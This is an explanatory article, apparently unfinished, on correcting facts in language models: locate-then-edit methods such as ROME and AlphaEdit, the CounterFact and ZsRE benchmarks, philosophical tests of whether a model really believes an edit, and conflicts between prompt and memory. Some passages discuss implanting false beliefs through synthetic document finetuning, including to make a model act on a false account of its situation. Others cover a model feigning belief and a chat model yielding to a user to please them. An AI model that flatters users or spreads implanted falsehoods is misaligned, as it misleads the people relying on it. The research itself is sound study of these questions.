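# Correcting What Language Models Learned in Training: Genuine Override and Surface Compliance

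## How a model's factual answers can be corrected

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. Training stores a great deal of factual information in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. *Parametric knowledge* is what the model can answer from its weights without help from the prompt. Some of it is wrong, and some goes out of date. Retraining a model from scratch to fix a single fact is far too expensive, so researchers have developed cheaper kinds of *correction*, which give the model a new fact to replace one it learned in training.

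Danielle Darrieux was a French film actress, and a typical model correctly completes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "French". A researcher then alters the model so that it completes the sentence with "English". "French" is the *original answer* and "English" is the *target answer*. Experimenters deliberately use a false correction because they learn more from it than from a true one, as the description of the datasets below explains.

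### How a transformer retrieves a fact

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers: 48 of them in GPT-2 XL and 28 in GPT-J, two older open models that much of this research uses. Each layer adds two contributions to the vector at each position:

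h(new) = h(old) + a + m

The vector h is the *hidden state* at that position, a is the output of the layer's attention part, and m is the output of its MLP part (a "multilayer perceptron", a small two-step network). Because layers only add to what is already there, researchers call the running sum the *residual stream*. Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. It consists of several *attention heads* working in parallel, each with its own weights that determine which earlier positions it draws on and what it copies from them. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "French" gets the highest probability.

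In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how such facts move through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They blocked the final position from attending to chosen earlier positions, a few layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Blocking attention to the subject's name in the middle and upper layers reduced that probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation ("the mother tongue of"), reduced it by 35 to 45%, in earlier layers.

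Geva and colleagues describe a sequence of steps based on these and other interventions. As the model processes the last token of the name, early MLP layers add information about the person to the hidden state there. By the upper layers, close to half of the fifty tokens that this state scores highest are related to the subject. Meanwhile, information about the relation moves to the final position. Attention heads in the upper layers then extract the matching attribute, "French", from the state at "Darrieux". The researchers saw this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions.

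*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) identifies "relation heads", which attend to the relation and hardly at all to the subject's name. They raise the probability of many answers of the right type, whoever the subject is. For the Darrieux prompt, they would raise the probability of language names in general. If the final answer is a sum of several such contributions, an edit that alters one of them presumably leaves the others unchanged.

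### Three routes to a new answer

The simplest way to correct a model's answer is to put the new fact in the prompt. For example, the user writes that Darrieux's mother tongue is English and then asks the question. This doesn't change the model's weights, and the correction lasts only as long as the text stays in the model's context. In-context knowledge editing is a more elaborate version that adds worked examples of when to apply the new fact and when to ignore it. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (Youssef, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2026) describes the standard recipe, which uses 32 such examples for every fact and takes almost a thousand tokens.

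*Knowledge editing* alters a chosen part of the model's weights, or attaches a small module, to change one fact and leave the others intact. The model then gives the new answer without a reminder in the prompt.

Fine-tuning also changes the weights, but it does so through further training, the same process that produced them. The researcher trains the model on text containing the new fact, adjusting the weights in many small steps until the model gives that text a high probability. The text can be just the single sentence about Darrieux. In synthetic document finetuning (SDF), it is a large set of generated documents written as though the fact were true. The boundary between fine-tuning and editing is unclear, and surveys often list fine-tuning on a single sentence as an editing method.

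### Locate-then-edit

The most studied family of editors is based on the account of retrieval above. If the model looks up facts about Darrieux in the MLP layers at the last token of the name, changing those layers should change the fact it retrieves. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced this approach with an editor called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing).

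"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT", the paper that introduced ROME, uses a method called causal tracing. The model is run normally on a factual prompt, then again with random noise added to the subject's name, which makes the right answer much less likely. A further run keeps the noise but restores a single hidden state from the normal run. If the answer recovers, that state carried the information. Averaged over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring one state at layer 15, at the last token of the name, raised it by 8.7 points. Most of that effect ran through MLP layers. Here, the *decisive token* means the last token of the subject's name, and the *decisive layer* means the layer chosen for the edit.

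The rule has exceptions. The decisive token is "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric" and "Windows" in "Windows Media Player". ROME also doesn't trace each fact before editing it. According to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), it uses one preset layer per model, chosen from averaged traces, such as layer 6 in GPT-J.

**Computing the desired hidden state.** W is the second weight matrix of the chosen MLP layer. When the model reads "Darrieux", a vector k enters W and the vector Wk comes out. Meng and colleagues treat this as a lookup in which k is the key and Wk is the stored value. Keeping the weights fixed, they use gradient descent to find a replacement output m that would make "English" the likely continuation. A second term in the objective keeps the model's continuations of "Danielle Darrieux is a" close to what they were, so that the model still describes her as an actress.

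**Solving for the weight change.** What remains is to find a change Δ to the matrix such that k now yields m. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, who also use the Darrieux example, point out that most editors in the family solve some variant of one problem. In its squared form it reads: choose the Δ that minimizes

Σᵢ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ ‖(W + Δ)kⱼ − mⱼ‖²

The index i runs over the facts to change and j over the facts to preserve. The left-hand sum measures the distance between the edited layer's outputs and the desired outputs. The right-hand sum penalizes disturbing other facts, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Nobody has a list of everything a model has learned, so editors estimate the preserved keys from a sample, typically 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. For those facts, the desired output is what the layer already produces, mⱼ = Wkⱼ, so the penalty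 reduces to λ Σⱼ ‖Δkⱼ‖².

Since the whole expression is quadratic in Δ, it has an exact solution. Stack the new keys as columns of a matrix K₁, their desired outputs as M₁ and the preserved keys as K₀. With λ = 1,

Δ = (M₁ − WK₁) K₁ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The bracket on the left is the current weights' error on the new facts. The inverse on the right reduces the change in directions that many preserved keys share. ROME edits one fact at a time and requires the new key to yield m exactly. An edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds. ROME's successor, MEMIT, inserts thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers.

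This procedure barely uses the relation. ROME computes k from the name preceded by random snippets of text, and uses "mother tongue" only in the search for m. The altered output therefore appears whenever the model processes "Danielle Darrieux", including in questions about her films. It does not appear when the question omits her name. Meng and colleagues note that their edits work in one direction, so a statement and its reversal need separate edits.

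Other editors work differently. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) drops the penalty and instead projects Δ onto the directions that the preserved keys do not use (their "null space"), so that ΔK₀ is zero or very nearly zero and the sampled facts stay unchanged. MEND trains a second network to convert the ordinary training gradient for a new fact into a small weight update. GRACE and WISE leave the original weights untouched and store new facts in an added memory module, with a mechanism that selects which questions go to it.

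### Scores and datasets

Researchers evaluate all editing methods with the same three standard tests. *CollabEdit* (2024), a paper on collaborative knowledge editing, shows the Darrieux record from the CounterFact dataset, with a prompt for each test.

| Score | Example prompt | The edit passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" | "English" is more probable than "French" |
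| Generalization | "Danielle Darrieux spoke the language" | "English" is more probable than "French" |
| Specificity | "The mother tongue of Léon Blum is" | "French" is still more probable than "English" |

*Efficacy* is measured on the prompt used for the edit. *Generalization* is measured on paraphrases of that prompt, some with an unrelated sentence in front. *Specificity* is measured on neighbours, which are other subjects for whom the original answer is true and should stay. Each score is the percentage of prompts that pass. On CounterFact, all three scores compare two prepared answers, so an efficacy of 99% means that the model gave the target a higher probability than the original answer on 99% of prompts. The model may still write something else when it answers freely.

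ZsRE, short for zero-shot relation extraction, is the older of the two common datasets and consists of questions with true answers. One record contains the question "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" (1958), a rewording of it, and an unrelated question, used to test specificity, about the end of the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike. The score is the accuracy of the answer itself. Meng and colleagues found that the specificity test was not sensitive enough to detect damage, because a randomly drawn question is rarely closely related to the edited fact. In their comparison, every editor scored between 23 and 25 on it, about the same as the unedited model.

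They built CounterFact to be harder. It has 21,919 records, each with a false target, two paraphrases and ten neighbour prompts. The false targets address a problem with earlier benchmarks, in which the answer to be installed was often one the model already rated as likely. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, report that before any edit, the open model Llama-3-8B scores 37% on ZsRE's efficacy test and 8% on CounterFact's. If a model prefers "English" for Darrieux after the edit, the edit is almost certainly the reason. The experimenter also knows what the model answered before, and can recognize the original answer if it returns. False targets are somewhat less realistic, because a false fact clashes with everything else the training data contained about Darrieux, whereas a true update to an outdated fact may clash with less.

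The figures below are percentages for GPT-J on CounterFact. Small differences mean little because the test samples vary somewhat and AlphaEdit's row shows results after 2,000 accumulated edits, whereas the other weight-changing editors made one edit at a time.

| Correction | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 19.3 | 82.7 | Youssef and colleagues |
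| New fact stated in the prompt | 95.9 | 87.9 | 53.4 | Youssef and colleagues |
| New fact plus 32 examples in the prompt | 100 | 97.3 | 76.5 | Youssef and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 100 | 96.6 | 10.3 | Meng and colleagues |
| Same, with a limit on weight changes | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | Meng and colleagues |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 | Meng and colleagues |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | Meng and colleagues |
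| AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 | Fang and colleagues |

The methods have similar efficacy but differ in the other two columns. Plain fine-tuning on one sentence carries over to paraphrases, but it also gives the new answer for nine neighbours in ten, so the model says that other French speakers speak English. Limiting the size of the weight changes protects the neighbours, but the new answer then fails to carry over to half the paraphrases. Even a bare statement in the prompt changes the answer for nearly half the neighbours, and the worked examples prevent most of these errors. On these numbers, ROME and AlphaEdit look like the methods that do well on all three measures, with a modest loss of specificity.

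The results are messier when edited models generate their own text. *SWEA* (2024), which proposes another editor, shows how GPT-J completes "Danielle Darrieux was born in" after her mother tongue is edited from French to English. MEMIT produces "London, England", ROME produces a string of garbled characters, and fine-tuning produces "English English". GRACE produces "France", which is compatible with an English mother tongue but is also what one would expect from an unedited model. These are single samples, so they show kinds of failure but not how common each is.

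In a larger test, *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used six editors to correct answers that the chat model Llama-2-7b had got wrong, then let the edited model reply in its own words. On average, 38.5% of the replies were correct, compared with 96.8% in earlier work. Much of the gap comes from how the earlier tests scored answers. Suresh and Hariharan reproduced AlphaEdit's efficacy of about 99% but found that the same edited models produced incoherent text. They could not determine whether the editing or a fault in the released code was responsible.

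Other edited models write fluently but still go back to the original answer. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, had edited models choose between the original and the target answer. In their example, the model generates the target, "DC Universe", when the question is open, but selects its original answer, "New Gods", when offered both. The efficacy score counts that edit as a success even though the new fact has not replaced the old one.

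## What would make a correction genuine

When an edited model gives the new answer to an open question but picks the old one from a list, one reader may call this a failed correction and another a partial success, because they have different standards in mind. At least six are in circulation. For Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, they come to this:

- *Assertion*: the model answers "English".
- *Consistency*: it answers "English" however the user words the question.
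- *Use*: it acts and reasons from the new fact. When it plans an interview with her, it does not book a French interpreter.
- *Robustness*: it keeps to "English" when a user objects or shows it a biography that gives French.
- *Representation*: inside the network, the statement that her mother tongue is English looks like the statements the model treats as true.
- *Erasure*: nobody can get "French" back out of the model, whether by clever prompting or by examining the weights.

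The usual scores measure little of this. Efficacy on CounterFact is an even weaker standard than assertion, and generalization tests consistency only weakly. Meeting one standard also doesn't guarantee meeting another, since a liar, for instance, represents the truth without asserting it.

### Four hard cases

Four cases from outside machine learning help to sort the standards, because people already have views about who believes what in them.

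| Case | Assertion | Consistency | Use | Robustness | Representation | Erasure | Belief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A parrot that says "That's red" | Yes | In one form only | No | Yes, trivially | No sign of it | No old fact to erase | No |
| An actor playing a flat-earther | Yes | In the role | In the role | Until the play ends | Presumably not | No | No |
| A cook who applies a fact at work but not at home | Yes | Mostly | At work | Probably | Unclear | No | Partly |
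| Someone who remembers a belief they gave up | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Presumably | No | Yes |

The parrot is an example from the philosopher Brandom, who points out that the bird does not treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green" or as implying "That's colored". On this view, which Brandom takes from Wilfrid Sellars, a response has content only through its place in a web of inferences. A model that completes one sentence with "English" and then discusses Darrieux's native French is much like the parrot. The parrot also passes the robustness test, but only because arguments have no effect on it. An edit that makes a model produce one word regardless of context would survive a debate for the same poor reason.

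The actor is harder to detect, because a good improviser can answer new questions as a flat-earther, draw out the consequences and keep answering hecklers all evening. The actor differs from a real believer when out of the role, or when staying in it would mean losing something, such as by missing a flight. Similarly, a model instructed to pretend that a false claim is true can score perfectly on several common belief tests, as the discussion of role-play below describes. This is one reason researchers look for evidence inside the network as well as in its answers.

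Suppose the cook learns that rinsing raw chicken spreads bacteria. She never rinses it at the restaurant, but she still does at home, as her family always has. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* treats such people as "in-between" cases, where it is not quite right either to ascribe the belief or to deny it. His main example is someone who sincerely asserts that all races are intellectually equal but tends to act as though they were not. Many corrected models seem to be in-between cases too. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model uses this law to solve physics problems but identifies it as false when asked to criticize a text that states it. A list of the conditions under which the model uses the law is more informative than a yes or no answer to whether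 it believes the law.

The last case concerns erasure, which a genuine correction does not require. *Unringing the bell*, a study of how to debrief people after false-memory experiments, recounts that the psychologist Jean Piaget remembered his nanny fighting off a kidnapper when he was a child. As an adult, he learned that she had invented the story. He stopped believing it but kept the vivid image, which psychologists call a nonbelieved memory. *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust* reports that when other people contradict a memory, belief in the event changes more easily than the recollection does. So a stored trace of an old fact, even a detailed one, does not show that anyone still believes it. A well-corrected model should still be able to recover "French", for example to explain what older biographies give as her mother tongue.

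The trace is not always harmless, though. In *Memories people no longer believe in can still affect them*, Burnell, Nash and colleagues (2022) discuss a man who remembered a piece of metal lodging in his eye, but a doctor then found nothing there. They argue that such memories can go on influencing people. The test for a model, too, is whether the old fact still affects its answers. Researchers can sometimes recover old facts from edited weights, which shows that the model still stores them but not that it relies on them. Erasing the old fact is also not enough for a genuine correction, since a model can forget "French" without coming to believe "English".

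In the table, the representation column matches the verdicts best, but its entries are guesses, and researchers studying a model must first show that they have found the right representation. It is safer to combine the standards and compare corrections with what the model already knows. Here, *genuine override* means that a model treats a correction as it treats facts it learned in pretraining, across wordings, tasks and challenges, and it is a matter of degree. *Surface compliance* means giving the target answer under some conditions while still relying on the original answer under others. Genuine override doesn't require erasing the original answer, because ordinary knowledge doesn't meet that standard either. A model that knows that the Earth orbits the Sun can also explain the opposite view.

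### From a failed test to an unchanged belief

A failed test shows that a corrected model did not change its belief only if several premises are true, and there is an objection to each.

*Before the correction, the model believed the original answer.* A high probability for "French" after one sentence is weak evidence that the model believed it before the edit, just as a high probability for "English" is weak evidence that it believes the new answer afterwards. Showing that an old belief survived therefore requires testing the old fact as thoroughly as the new one.

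A model could believe the new fact and still fail the test, because behavior also depends on other beliefs and on wishes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet. A chat model that has learned to please its users might likewise give in to one user's objection without changing what it would tell the next user. A model might also fail because it cannot carry out two-step reasoning. It would then fail to reason from the edited fact that Darrieux's native language is English, but also from the unedited fact that Léon Blum's is French. Running the same test on unedited facts therefore distinguishes incompetence from a failure to believe the new fact.

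For a correction to be genuine, the same believer must have given both answers. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), a language model's beliefs change easily with context, and models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If a model answers "English" as one character and "French" as another, neither character contradicts itself.

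Belief can be partial, as the example of the cook shows. If there are in-between cases, a failure narrows the range of situations in which the model holds the new fact, but the model may still hold it in others.

A model that lacks the new belief has not necessarily kept the old one, because editing can destroy a fact without replacing it. The garbled text that followed ROME's edit of the Darrieux fact, for example, is not evidence that the model still believed the answer was French. Returning the exact original answer is better evidence that the old belief survived than another wrong answer would be, although a model might also guess "French" from how the name looks.

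If a correction fails a test that meets these objections, the result supports the narrower claim that, under the tested condition, the correction does not work the way the model's ordinary knowledge does.

### Grounds for speaking of belief

All of this assumes that "belief" can sensibly be applied to a language model. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), the best-known defence of using the word so broadly, describes a way of predicting behaviour called the *intentional stance*. It involves treating a thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. Dennett argues that anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively in this way is a believer, and that being a believer involves nothing more.

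Dennett argues that his theory doesn't imply that a lectern has beliefs. The lectern stays put, as it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilized world and wanted to remain there, but this description predicts nothing that we didn't already know. A thermostat is a slightly better candidate for having beliefs, but its "belief" that the room is cold has so few connections to the world that the same device could regulate the water level in a tank. Each added sense or ability reduces the number of interpretations that fit.

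The thermostat is a useful comparison for edits. If an edit affects a single prompt, the altered state could be a belief about Darrieux or a habit of writing "English" after certain words. Each further task in which the model uses the fact correctly makes it less plausible that the state is just a habit. Dennett also holds that when someone seems to have contradictory beliefs, the stance gives no clear answer, and there may be no hidden fact about which belief the person really has. The same could be true of a half-corrected model.

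Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this idea into an experiment. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. For every case they asked for 16 outputs, including a stated probability, bets and yes-or-no decisions. They then assumed that one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, stood for the model's degree of belief, and that each yes-or-no decision depended on it through a simple rising curve:

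logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0

If a model acts on a belief, an observer should be able to infer that belief from some of the model's outputs and predict the rest. This worked well for the most capable models, with scores between 0.8 and 0.95 on a measure of correct ranking where guessing gives 0.5. Weaker models scored much lower.

A second experiment bears on whether a belief belongs to the model or to a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several separate times and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. The same weights can therefore produce somewhat different beliefs in two conversations. Neither experiment involved corrected facts, and much of the editing research uses small or old models,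 for which attributing beliefs probably helps less in predicting behavior.

Philosophers disagree about whether behaviour is enough to establish what someone believes. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism about Belief*, argues that actual and potential behaviour and experience settle the matter, whatever mechanism produces them. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, accept that many theories of belief require no internal representation, but they think behaviour is poor evidence of what a language model believes. Researchers measure human beliefs by offering bets, but a language model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about them. Researchers can, however, read and alter every number inside the model. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken the objection about bets for current models, whose bets fit their stated probabilities fairly well, but they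 don't affect the point about access to the model's internals.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like:

- Accuracy: on questions where the model should know the answer, the representation mostly marks true statements as true.
- Coherence: it gives the same result for different wordings of one claim and respects logic, so that a statement and its negation get opposite marks.
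- Uniformity: it works in the same way for cities, numbers and any other subject.
- Use: the model relies on it to decide what to write. To check this, a researcher can flip the representation and see whether the answers get worse.

Each condition comes in degrees, and the more fully a representation meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief. No single condition is enough. Earlier researchers had trained *probes*, classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to separate true statements from false ones. The probes were more than 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40 and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had evidently picked up something that coincided with truth in the original data. A probe that seems to detect belief in an edited fact could have the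 same flaw.

Anthropic's 2025 work on synthetic document finetuning (SDF) avoided much of this with a behavioural definition: a model believes a claim if it consistently acts as though the claim is true. This is easy to test, but a model that consistently pretended to believe the claim would also pass. Slocum and colleagues, who built on that work, instead measure *belief depth*, which covers how far the model applies the implanted fact in related tasks, whether the fact holds up under scrutiny and challenge, and whether its internal representation resembles that of true statements. These measures correspond to the use, robustness and representation standards above.

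### Comparison with rational belief revision

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs ought to change over time. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) addresses that question. It observes that editing research aims to add new knowledge without creating inconsistency, a goal borrowed from *belief revision*, the study of how a rational agent should take in new information. In the classical theory, known as AGM, beliefs are sentences that the agent either accepts or doesn't. When a new sentence contradicts old ones, the agent gives up those that explain and inform least, but there is no agreed rule for choosing them. Bayesian theories replace acceptance with degrees of belief, called *credences*, and update them by the laws of probability. Hase and colleagues treat the Bayesian version as the gold standard and list twelve open problems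 in applying it to language models.

Five of the problems concern what an edit should achieve, and the most damaging is that its consequences are often undetermined. Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both might be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and the edit doesn't determine how probable "American" should now be for Obama. Philosophers have proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but there is often no clear way to rank the candidates. The problem is worse for more drastic edits. If the moon were made of cheese, it is unclear whether the Apollo crews would have brought back cheese and reported it as rock.

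The right conclusion also depends on what else the agent believes. Seeing a non-black object that isn't a raven is slight evidence that all ravens are black, and its strength depends on how many unseen objects the agent thinks there are. Two rational agents can therefore draw different conclusions from the same observation, and Hase and colleagues know of no editing study that checks a model's background beliefs before marking its conclusions wrong. Edits also come without a source or conversational context, so the model has no grounds for deciding whether to accept them. The remaining problem in this group is that staying consistent takes effort, which an agent with other things to do should limit.

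Darrieux's case is milder but has the same structure. If her mother tongue was English, she may have been born in London, or in France to English-speaking parents. The edit leaves both possibilities open but rules out French as her mother tongue.

Benchmarks have three more problems. First, it can be hard to determine how one fact should change the probability of another. Even experts would struggle to say how much more likely a newly discovered species is to be venomous once we know that it is a vertebrate. Second, some test items have no single right answer. CounterFact gives Tom Hanks's profession as "actor", though a web search lists thirteen professions for him. Third, benchmarks rely on false corrections. Hase and colleagues point to earlier evidence that inserting a falsehood is easier than correcting a mistake, so success on false facts may overstate how well a method repairs real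 errors.

The final four problems are about whether models have beliefs that anyone can edit. A model trained on the writing of millions of people may simulate many agents rather than be one, which would make it unclear whose belief an edit changes. It may also be more like a database, in which case any inconsistency is the fault of whoever filled it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) adds that the training text is itself incoherent, so it is unclear why a model trained on it should have to be logically coherent. Hase and colleagues reply in part that later training towards truthful answers gives some reason to expect consistency from a model, though nobody knows how much.

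The other two problems are more technical. The first is that pretraining never requires a model to revise a belief, so there is little reason to expect a few more steps of word prediction to make it revise one rationally. Models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved reliable, though, which is some evidence to the contrary. The second is that a model can express a credence of 80% in two ways, by giving an answer a probability of 0.8 or by writing "I am 80% sure", and an edit to one may leave the other unchanged.

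### A test with an exact answer

Hase and colleagues built a synthetic dataset for which they could calculate the missing answer key. They drew people, places and properties from Wikidata and added dependencies between properties, so that where someone studied, for example, affects their likely occupation. From this they generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences, some deliberately contradictory, and trained an 83-million-parameter transformer on them from scratch. The model memorized more than 90% of the 100,000 underlying facts.

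They fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences, and it works by counting. If n(o) is the number of sentences that give a person the property o, such as a particular school, the probability of o is

p(o) = (1 + n(o)) / Σ (1 + n(o′))

where the sum runs over all the possible values o′. An occupation depends on the school, so its probability is an average over schools:

p(occupation) = Σ p(occupation | school) · p(school)

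An edit counts as new observations, either 1,000 of them or just enough to bring the new fact to a probability of at least 0.95. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an edit changes which school a person attended, the new school has a probability of 0.95, and 60% of its former students are politicians. The probability that this person is a politician should then be at least 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, and the language model should give a similar probability.

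The edited model learned new facts but generally did not update the answers that depended on them. In one case, the researchers changed the school of a woman named Grace Stone Coates, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model learned the school without inferring the new occupation. Across the 5,000 test cases, it gave the edited fact correctly every time, and its answers about other people hardly changed. Its answers about dependent properties of the same person agreed with the Bayesian model 76% of the time, down from 93%. The 76% overstates how well the edits worked, because many of them should not change the dependent answer. Where the answer should have changed, agreement fell from 97% to 1%.

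The edited model behaved as if its beliefs were stored like a list of sentences, where changing one leaves the rest alone until somebody works out the consequences. The encyclopedia's entry on belief contrasts this with beliefs stored like a map, where moving a mountain automatically changes its distance from everything else.

The result has limits that Hase and colleagues acknowledge. The model was tiny, and a larger one might do better. They used one editing method, a restricted form of fine-tuning applied to the MLP layers, and one of many possible Bayesian models. The logical tests also show why a baseline matters. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to one. The model's average error was 0.22 before the edit and 0.23 after, so the edit explains little of the error.

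### Standards that depend on the purpose

One reply to the twelve problems is that they apply mainly to the demand that a corrected model believe exactly what an ideal reasoner would, which nobody has to make. Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions come in degrees and are tied to what is useful to the people studying the model. Genuine override is a similarly modest standard, because it compares the correction with the model's own ordinary knowledge. Checking whether a model uses an edited fact as readily as an unedited one doesn't require knowing the right probability that a new vertebrate is venomous.

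Experimenters can also reduce the uncertainty about consequences by testing only those that follow on any reading, such as that Darrieux was not a native speaker of French. Or they can specify in advance what else would be true. For each false fact, Slocum and colleagues write several paragraphs describing its background and implications. If the false fact is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the description can state whether the year changes length, and the model's answers can be checked against it.

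How thorough an override must be depends on its purpose. If a chatbot needs the name of a new prime minister, it may be enough for it to give the name consistently and draw the obvious consequences. A safety researcher who wants a model to act on a false account of its situation needs that account to hold up even when the model has reason to doubt it. Someone removing dangerous or private information needs something close to erasure, even though erasure is a poor test of belief.

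This reply does not settle whose belief an edit changes if the model plays many characters. Comparison with ordinary knowledge is also a weak test for an incoherent model, since a correction can match the rest of what the model knows and still be of little use. Finally, researchers could abuse a standard that varies with the purpose by choosing the purpose after seeing the results, so they need to state in advance which conditions the correction has to hold under.

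## Corrections given in the prompt

When a prompt states that Darrieux's mother tongue was English, the model can answer "English" from the prompt or "French" from its training. Researchers call this a *context-memory conflict*. Some have found that models often ignore the prompt's claim, and others that models nearly always repeat it.

### Why the published rates disagree

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions that a model could answer from a passage and replaced the answer in the passage with another name of the same type. One altered passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When they asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany". They scored models by the *memorization ratio*:

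M = p(original) / (p(original) + p(substitute))

Here p(original) is the share of questions on which the model keeps its original answer, and p(substitute) is the share on which it gives the answer now in the passage.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that such passages were too easy to spot. In their example, "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", everything except the swapped name still fits Washington, D.C. They instead had ChatGPT write a new passage for each false answer, such as the claim that Jeff Dean rather than Demis Hassabis is chief scientist of Google DeepMind. Models given only this kind of passage usually switched to the false answer.

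*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares the earlier study, where models kept their answer from memory about 47% of the time, with the later one, where they took the passage's answer about 96% of the time. It attributes the gap to how coherent the passages were. The best support for this comes from Xie and colleagues, who tested the same models on passages with swapped names and on generated passages. With swapped names, the models often kept their original answers even though they were instructed to use the passage. But the two kinds of passage differed in more than coherence, because the generated ones also include arguments for their answers. For example, one that gives Néma as the capital of France cites "the official government website of France".

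Jeripity Venkata's experiments don't fit the explanation very well. They did not vary coherence, as the paper acknowledges, and gave the false answer in one bare sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter". Claude Sonnet 4.6 still adopted the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. So these models can adopt a false answer without a fluent, well-argued passage. It may be enough that nothing else in the text contradicts the new answer.

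The two older studies also used very different models. Longpre and colleagues tested models they had fine-tuned to answer questions from a single passage. Models trained on Natural Questions, a set of search queries, returned the original answer up to 20% of the time, while models trained on questions about news articles did so up to 75% of the time. Both tests used the same method of swapping names, so incoherent passages cannot explain the difference.

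The memorization ratio can mislead too. It leaves out answers that match neither name, which were common in that study. If a model keeps the original answer on 20% of questions, gives the substitute on 50% and writes something else on the rest, its ratio is 20/(20 + 50), or 29%. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a low ratio may also mean the model never knew the original answer.

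Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested coherence on 31 models with prompts like "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" Replacing the false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens raised the rate of target answers on every model, by a median of 19 percentage points. They also tested the original false sentence with an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between it and the question. This raised the rate from 29% to 93% on the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an older family of open models, so a coherent passage may work on Pythia largely because it is long. In other families, the unrelated paragraph sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it by up to 39 points, so length alone does not explain the coherent passage's effect there. Coherence matters, but it probably accounts for only part of the gap between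 47% and 96%.

### Model, fact and wording

Fouilhé and colleagues found that larger models return the original answer more often, partly because they know more. The smaller models could not name the author of any book even without a conflict, so they had no original answer to return. Facts about well-known countries were also harder to correct than facts about obscure ones in 17 of the 31 models, but not in the largest, Qwen3-32B. Perhaps a model trained on enough text stores even rare facts firmly. Training after pretraining had no consistent effect. It lowered the rate of original answers by 13 points on average in the Qwen3 family and raised it by 21 in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3.

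The wording of the question had the largest effect. For Qwen3-14B, replacing the question-and-answer format with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" shifted the rate of original answers by 95 percentage points. A percentage from a single prompt template is therefore weak evidence about the model.

The wording of the correction also matters. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, expressed each of 3,462 false facts in 19 ways. They counted a model as accepting that London is the capital of France only if it then answered yes to London and no to Paris, which is a stricter test than most. Commands ("Remember that..."), formal language, appeals to authority and a tone suited to a child were more persuasive than average. Hedged claims and reports of someone else's belief were less persuasive, as they should be. But "Suppose London is the capital of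 France" was also among the more persuasive forms, even though it doesn't claim that anything is true. A model that answers yes to London after that sentence is presumably going along with a premise, and it may be doing the same after an ordinary assertion.

### What the model takes the question to be

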